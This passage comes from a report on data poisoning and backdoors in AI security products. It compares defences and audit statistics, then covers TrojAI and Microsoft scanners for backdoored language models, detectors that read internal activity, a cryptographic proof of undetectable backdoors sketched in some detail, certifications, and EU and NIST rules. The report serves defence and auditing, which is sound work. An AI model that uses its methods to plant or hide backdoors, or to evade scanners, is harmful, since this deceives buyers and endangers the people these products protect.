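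The company should restart training from the April version or from the beginning, leaving out everything the feed supplied after April. Continuing to train the August version on clean files is quicker but riskier, because a backdoor can survive that training.

Rolling back to an older model requires a saved copy of it, dated records of the training data and a reliable start date for the attack. If a data feed had been poisoned since March, for example, a model saved in April would be unsafe too. A vendor that rents its language model can't roll it back unless the supplier still offers an older version.

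Splitting the data among many models makes this kind of cleaning faster. A bad sample affects only the model trained on its group, so the vendor can delete the sample and retrain that model alone. For Levine and Feizi's 3,000 digit-recognition models, retraining one would take about 16 seconds, while retraining all of them on one processor would take more than 13 hours. The vendor saves less time if the attacker's samples are spread over many groups.

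### The defences compared

Only voting on training data and RobustRAG offer a guarantee, and each guarantee holds only up to a certain number of poisoned samples. A vendor can calculate that number for a given verdict, but it can't observe how many poisoned samples it has collected.

| Defence | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models that vote | Few poisoned samples compared with the lead in the vote | The verdict that clean data would have given | Lower accuracy, and many models to run for each input |
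| PBP | A neural network the vendor can alter, and clean files | Nothing | About two percentage points of accuracy |
| RobustRAG | Few planted texts among those retrieved, and genuine texts that agree | That planted texts can't overturn the answer, within the limit | About seven times the response time in one test |
| TRIS | At least ten retrieved texts, and planted ones that copy the question or contradict what the model knows | Nothing | About 0.01 seconds per question, or 16 to 19 seconds more with the consistency check |
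| Reranker | Planted texts that seem less relevant than genuine ones | Nothing | One extra model, which many products already have |
| RevPRAG | Access to the model's internal activity, and examples of similar attacks | Nothing | Very little time, but false alarms |
| TRACE | Access to the model, and several planted texts that push the same answer | Nothing | One to nine seconds per question, and many false alarms |
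| Rollback and retraining | A saved clean version and a known start date | Removal of the poison, if the records are complete | Weaker detection of recent threats until training finishes |

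## Can a buyer, auditor or regulator check a finished product?

A buyer, auditor or regulator can only partly check a finished product. An accuracy test shows how often the product errs on ordinary inputs, and a scanner can find some kinds of backdoor in some models, but neither can show that a model is free of poisoned data. The usual certifications for face checks and antivirus products don't include tests for poisoning. A buyer can learn more from the vendor's records and from a trial attack on the vendor's own training process.

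### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an auditor gives a malware detector 3,000 malicious files and it catches every one. If the detector's true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all n files is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The auditor looks for the highest miss rate, p, that would still produce no misses 5% of the time. For 3,000 files, p is about 0.1%, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is roughly 0.05. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than about one file in 1,000. This limit is approximately 3/n for n files, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million files without a miss.

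The limit applies only to files like those in the test, and an attacker designs a backdoor's trigger to be unlike anything in those files. The attacker then puts the trigger in every malicious file, so a detector that misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the auditor's files can still miss all of the attacker's.

Without further clues, an auditor has no realistic chance of guessing the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion possible three-word triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years.

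Knowledge bases and enrolled templates also change after the test. An auditor who asks an assistant 3,000 questions on Monday won't detect a page that a scammer plants in its knowledge base on Tuesday. If one customer record in a million contains an impostor's face, a check of 3,000 random records will miss it 99.7% of the time.

### The TrojAI programme

Scanners are designed to find a backdoor when its trigger is unknown. The largest public test of them was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams built detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods that worked best.

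**Weight analysis** compares statistics of a model's parameters with those of other models, some clean and some poisoned. It is fast and doesn't require running the model. But it works best on small models, and someone buying a single product rarely has the other models needed for comparison.

**Trigger inversion** uses software to search for one small change that pushes a set of ordinary inputs to the same answer. In a clean malware detector, no small change should make many different malicious files look harmless. If the software finds one, it may have found the trigger or something close to it. The search takes much more computing, and it relies on the trigger being small and always the same.

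TrojAI scored detectors by the chance that they would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the best trigger-inversion scores the report lists for some of the test rounds:

| Models under test | Date of round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
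| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The Android result is the most encouraging for security products. The organisers chose the triggers with SHAP, as Severi and colleagues had done, changed only features that a real app could change, and left the labels correct. The network traffic models also had SHAP-based triggers and correct labels, but the score was only 0.71, meaning that the clean model looked more suspicious than the poisoned one in 29% of pairs.

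The perfect score for language models covers only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, because the organisers had included no others. They later tried the four leading detectors on models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Only 12 models had weaker backdoors, and in an earlier round, on models that answer questions, weaker backdoors made little difference. Still, a backdoor that works half the time would be enough for a criminal who sends out thousands of malicious files.

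Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily became too closely fitted to one round's models, so a change in the training settings could disrupt them. Clean models caused false alarms because they sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. A buyer may still want to know about that kind of false alarm. The programme did not cover audio and speech models, so its scores don't measure how well detectors would work on voice checks. It also left larger language models, such as those with more than seven billion parameters, to future research.

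### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Trigger inversion is hard to apply to language models because there are so many possible phrases to search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to repeat what it has memorised. Their scanner, which they built at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks words. Some of the resulting texts closely match examples from the model's fine-tuning, and poisoned examples tend to come out more exactly than clean ones.
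2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these texts, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of the recurring strings in front of ordinary questions. Each piece gets a better score if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the model's output becomes more predictable, and if the output differs from the usual answer.
4. It tries the ten best pieces on further questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

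The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

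These are good results, but the test was narrow. The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, using only two trigger phrases. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. None of them raised a false alarm, but by the same calculation as for the malware detector, the true rate could still be as high as about 21%.

The last step could be difficult for security products. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A scam checker that only answers "safe" or "dangerous" gives many identical answers even when it is clean, so it would probably need a different measure. The scanner also needs the model's files (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026), so it can't check a model that a vendor rents over the internet. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider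 defence.

Rival scanners did worse in these tests than their inventors had reported. One, BAIT, had a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round. It tries each possible first word of a hidden response and checks whether the model then completes a fixed sentence with unusual confidence. On Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, BAIT detected 92% of the backdoors in one family and 77% in another, while their own scanner detected 100% and 83%. Their scanner may also do worse when other people choose the models.

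One later experiment points that way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 short texts from the model without giving it a question. Only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and it would not have set the backdoor off. The experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step. Bullwinkel and colleagues had also limited their method mainly to fixed phrases, but an attacker can choose a different kind of trigger.

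Other attempts have had mixed results:

- Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They already knew what the backdoor made the model do, which is more than an auditor would know. Their methods worked on simple examples and failed in more realistic ones.
- *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of many techniques, found that some could flag poisoned models but none could reliably bring the backdoor to light. The search was more likely to turn up jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules without any backdoor.
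- *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models, and it rated clean models "suspicious" because they had unusual features of their own.

A buyer who rejects every suspicious model may therefore reject good ones, while a buyer who ignores the warnings gains nothing from the scan.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor can track a model's internal activity as it runs, instead of searching for the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on language models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. These features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

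However, the researchers knew the trigger and could compare examples with and without it. They also found that a feature can detect the trigger without controlling the behaviour that follows, so switching off the most obvious feature might leave the backdoor working.

*Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) presents two backdoor detectors for face recognition models. One, a form of weight analysis, learns how the parameters of clean face models normally vary and flags any model outside that range. An auditor would need a set of clean models to define the normal range, but a commercial vendor's design may have no public equivalents.

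The other detector, called model pairing, works while the product is in use. Two face models process the same picture, and a small translator converts one model's description of the face into the form the other uses. If the two descriptions don't match, the picture may contain a trigger that affects only one of the models. A bank can use this method without knowing what the trigger is, and it could buy the two models from different suppliers to reduce the chance that both have the same backdoor. But the bank has to run two models for every login, and it needs access to the descriptions, which a rented face-comparison service may not provide. Pairing also can't detect a false enrolled template.

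### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Even better scanners will not catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company can plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

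One version of the attack uses digital signatures, which nobody can forge without the secret key. The company adds a small checking circuit to the finished model. The circuit treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit reverses the decision. Otherwise, the original model's decision stands. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that the altered model treats differently, so its tests can't expose the circuit. An expert who examined the model's parameters might notice the circuit, but still couldn't make it reverse a decision.

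The other version hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that gives an application x the score

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

and approves it if the score is positive. Training sets the weights w. The numbers g and b are random, and the company is supposed to draw them honestly. Instead, it chooses a secret vector s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the total. A refusal becomes an approval.

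These numbers look like ordinary random ones to anyone who doesn't know s. Telling them apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. Quantum-resistant encryption relies on the same kind of problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. How far this applies to security products depends on what the attacker controls. In the proof, the attacker trains the model, or at least picks its random numbers. A criminal who uploads files to VirusTotal or edits a web page can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues also remark, without proving it, that existing statistical methods would probably still detect backdoors planted through poisoned data. However, Utomo and colleagues' stealthiest attack mostly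 got past a filter of this general kind. Such methods also require the training data, which the buyer of a finished product usually doesn't have.

The proof rules out a universal test that could certify any finished model, whoever made it. It does not imply that every real backdoor is as well hidden as those in the proof, and its strongest version covers only networks with a single hidden layer, not language models or modern face extractors.

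The bank could protect itself in other ways, but each has a weakness:

| Protection | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Require proof that the company ran the agreed training program, with random numbers the bank supplied | It costs far more computing than the training itself, and doesn't work if the bank relies on the company's expertise to design the training |
| Train the finished model a little more | The company can build a network that further training of the usual kind doesn't change at all |
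| Add random noise to each application and average the results | The company can use larger changes if it knows how much noise to expect |

### What present certificates measure

Vendors often answer questions about security with a certificate or a test score. The common ones are useful, but none involves searching for triggers, inspecting training data or trying to plant a false record.

NIST's evaluations of face recognition work much like its TrojAI tests. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on large sets of photos that the developers don't have. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, specifies how laboratories should present photos, masks and other fakes to a product and how they should report the results. It calls for a separate error rate for each kind of fake, so that good results against photos don't obscure a weakness against masks.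 But it sets no pass mark, so a buyer needs to see the error rates. Antivirus laboratories expose products to recent malware and to harmless programs, and count the mistakes.

| Test | What it measures | A poisoned product that could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| NIST face-recognition evaluation | False matches and false non-matches | An extractor that matches any two people who wear the trigger |
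| Liveness test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Fakes accepted and real people rejected | A liveness check that passes any photo containing the trigger |
| Independent antivirus test | Malware missed and harmless programs blocked | A detector that passes any file containing the trigger |

One of the liveness detectors that Iwamatsu and colleagues poisoned had a slightly lower error rate than the clean version, so a buyer comparing error rates would have chosen the poisoned one.

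A test result also applies only to the version tested. The vendor may have retrained the model since, or the app may use a different version from the one the vendor sent to the laboratory. This matters most for antivirus products and scam checkers, which can receive new data several times a day.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. The attacks it names include data poisoning, which manipulates training data, and model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks.

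That wording fits a poisoned malware collection or a bad checkpoint. It fits a planted web page less well, because an assistant looks the page up rather than training on it. A regulator could still rely on the article's broader requirement that outsiders should not be able to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its weaknesses.

The article doesn't say how much resistance is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard it is to connect the article's legal terms with what researchers can measure, and is meant to help the people writing the technical standards and benchmarks.

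The larger gap for consumers is that many of these products don't count as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) includes remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A bank's comparison of a selfie with a passport would normally be excluded. Ordinary malware scanners and scam checkers aren't on the list either. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, and these may settle some borderline cases.

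Even for high-risk systems, the duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems, including those for biometrics, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that already have their own safety laws has until 2 August 2028.

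NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* are more useful to someone buying an identity check. They require organisations that use machine learning in identity services to tell the businesses relying on them how they trained their models, on what data, how often they update them and how the models performed in tests. The organisations must also assess the risks using NIST's general framework for AI. The guidelines apply to US federal services and to providers that choose to follow them. They don't require a test for backdoors, but they give buyers grounds to ask for information that suppliers often prefer to keep private.

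EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets basic security requirements for AI systems from design to retirement and treats data poisoning as one of the threats. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A vendor that follows it has probably thought about where its data comes from, but following the standard doesn't prove that a particular model wasn't trained on poisoned data.

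### What a buyer can ask for

A bank, employer or phone company can require some of this evidence in the contract. It can write in the substance of Article 15 of the AI Act without waiting for the Act, even for a product that the Act doesn't class as high-risk.

| Request | A useful answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources | Names of threat feeds, datasets and starting models, with dates and an account of who can add to each | "We use trusted industry sources" |
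| Update and rollback policy | How the vendor tests each update, how long it keeps old versions, and how quickly it restored one in its last drill | A promise of frequent updates |
| Incident history | False records and suspicious samples found, how long they stayed in use, and which customers they affected | "No known incidents", with no description of how the vendor looks for them |
| Independent attack tests | The attacker's assumed knowledge, the amount of poison, the number of runs and all the results | A high detection rate on ordinary malware or faces |

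A vendor may have good reasons not to publish a full list of its data sources. Attackers could use the list to choose where to plant data, and some suppliers insist on secrecy. The buyer can offer to keep the list confidential or let an outside auditor inspect it.

A vendor that found and removed 40 planted reports last year has shown that it can detect at least some of them, although disclosing them may make its incident history look worse than an empty one.

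Attack tests are the most informative item, because they examine the process that will produce next month's model as well as today's. The laboratory should work on a private copy of the product so that no poison reaches customers. For a malware detector, the laboratory could submit altered files as an outsider would, let the usual antivirus engines label them, and have the vendor train models with different amounts of poison. Each amount needs several training runs, because chance can make a large difference, as it did in the *SilentCall* experiment.

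To test an assistant that looks things up, the laboratory could add a false page to the copied knowledge base, then check whether the assistant repeats it, whether the vendor notices, and how long it takes for every stored copy to disappear. To test a face check, it could try to enrol volunteers with morphs or printed patches. It should also mix in clean models and genuine documents without telling the vendor which are which, as NIST did in TrojAI, because otherwise a vendor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

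Repeated retraining may be too expensive for a small vendor, but the vendor could limit the test to its fine-tuning data and knowledge base. Individual customers can't commission these tests, so they depend on organisations that test consumer products. Those organisations could add a planted web page or a false "safe" report to their existing trials of scam checkers at modest cost, as long as the vendor supplies a separate copy of the checker to test.
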